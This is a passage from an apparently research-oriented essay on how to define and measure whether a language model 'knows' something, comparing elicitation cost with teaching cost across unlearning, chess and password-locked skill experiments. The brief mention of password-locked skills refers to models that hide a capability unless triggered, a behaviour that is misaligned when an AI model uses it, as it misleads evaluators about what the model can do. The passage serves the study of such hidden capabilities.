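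A similar disagreement arises over things a model can derive. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) suppresses a model's recall of an algorithm, then tests whether the model can work it out again with various levels of hint. If it succeeds without a hint, its remaining knowledge was apparently enough to derive the algorithm. But the unlearning only rewards the model for readable answers that don't reveal the algorithm, so the model could be recalling it rather than deriving it. To rule this out, an experimenter would need a model that never saw the algorithm in training. Hints supply part of the answer, so the elicitation cost should include the information they contain.

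### A line or a curve

Vergara-Browne and colleagues report how performance rises with the length of the program instead of drawing a yes-or-no line. A curve is more useful when people have different budgets. If it takes 300 labels to reach 80% accuracy and 3,000 to reach 95%, the vault's owner with her 500 labels can see that she will get the lower accuracy, and a company with more staff can see what accuracy it would get. Neither could learn this from a report that the model "knows" the fact at 1,000 labels.

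Someone deciding whether to approve a plan or publish a model's weights needs a threshold, but she can choose her own and apply it to the curve, so the definition doesn't have to set one. A threshold in the definition is more useful for classifying many facts at once, or for saying in general whether fine-tuning elicits knowledge or teaches it.

Whether such a threshold would be arbitrary depends on how elicitation costs are distributed. Suppose an experimenter measures 600 facts in one model and finds their costs spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) from one label to a million. Doubling the threshold then changes the status of about 30 facts, wherever it starts. If instead half the facts require fewer than 100 labels and the other half more than 10,000, any threshold in between gives the same classification and would mark a real division between the facts.

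There is some evidence for such a gap. *Bits That Count* found that elicitation and teaching differ by orders of magnitude. For password-locked skills, results were flat between four and 512 demonstrations, so the exact threshold hardly matters there. But these experiments mostly compare models that clearly have a skill with models that clearly lack it, so they don't show what happens when a model has learned only part of a skill.

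Marosi and Antal tested this by varying how much of the skill their chess models had already been taught. Models that had already trained on 3% of the positions in check needed about a quarter as much further training to reach the target as models that had trained on none. For this skill, partial teaching produced an intermediate elicitation cost rather than taking the model straight from a high cost to a low one. Measuring all six kinds of fact in one model, each at several stages of learning, would show whether this pattern is general.
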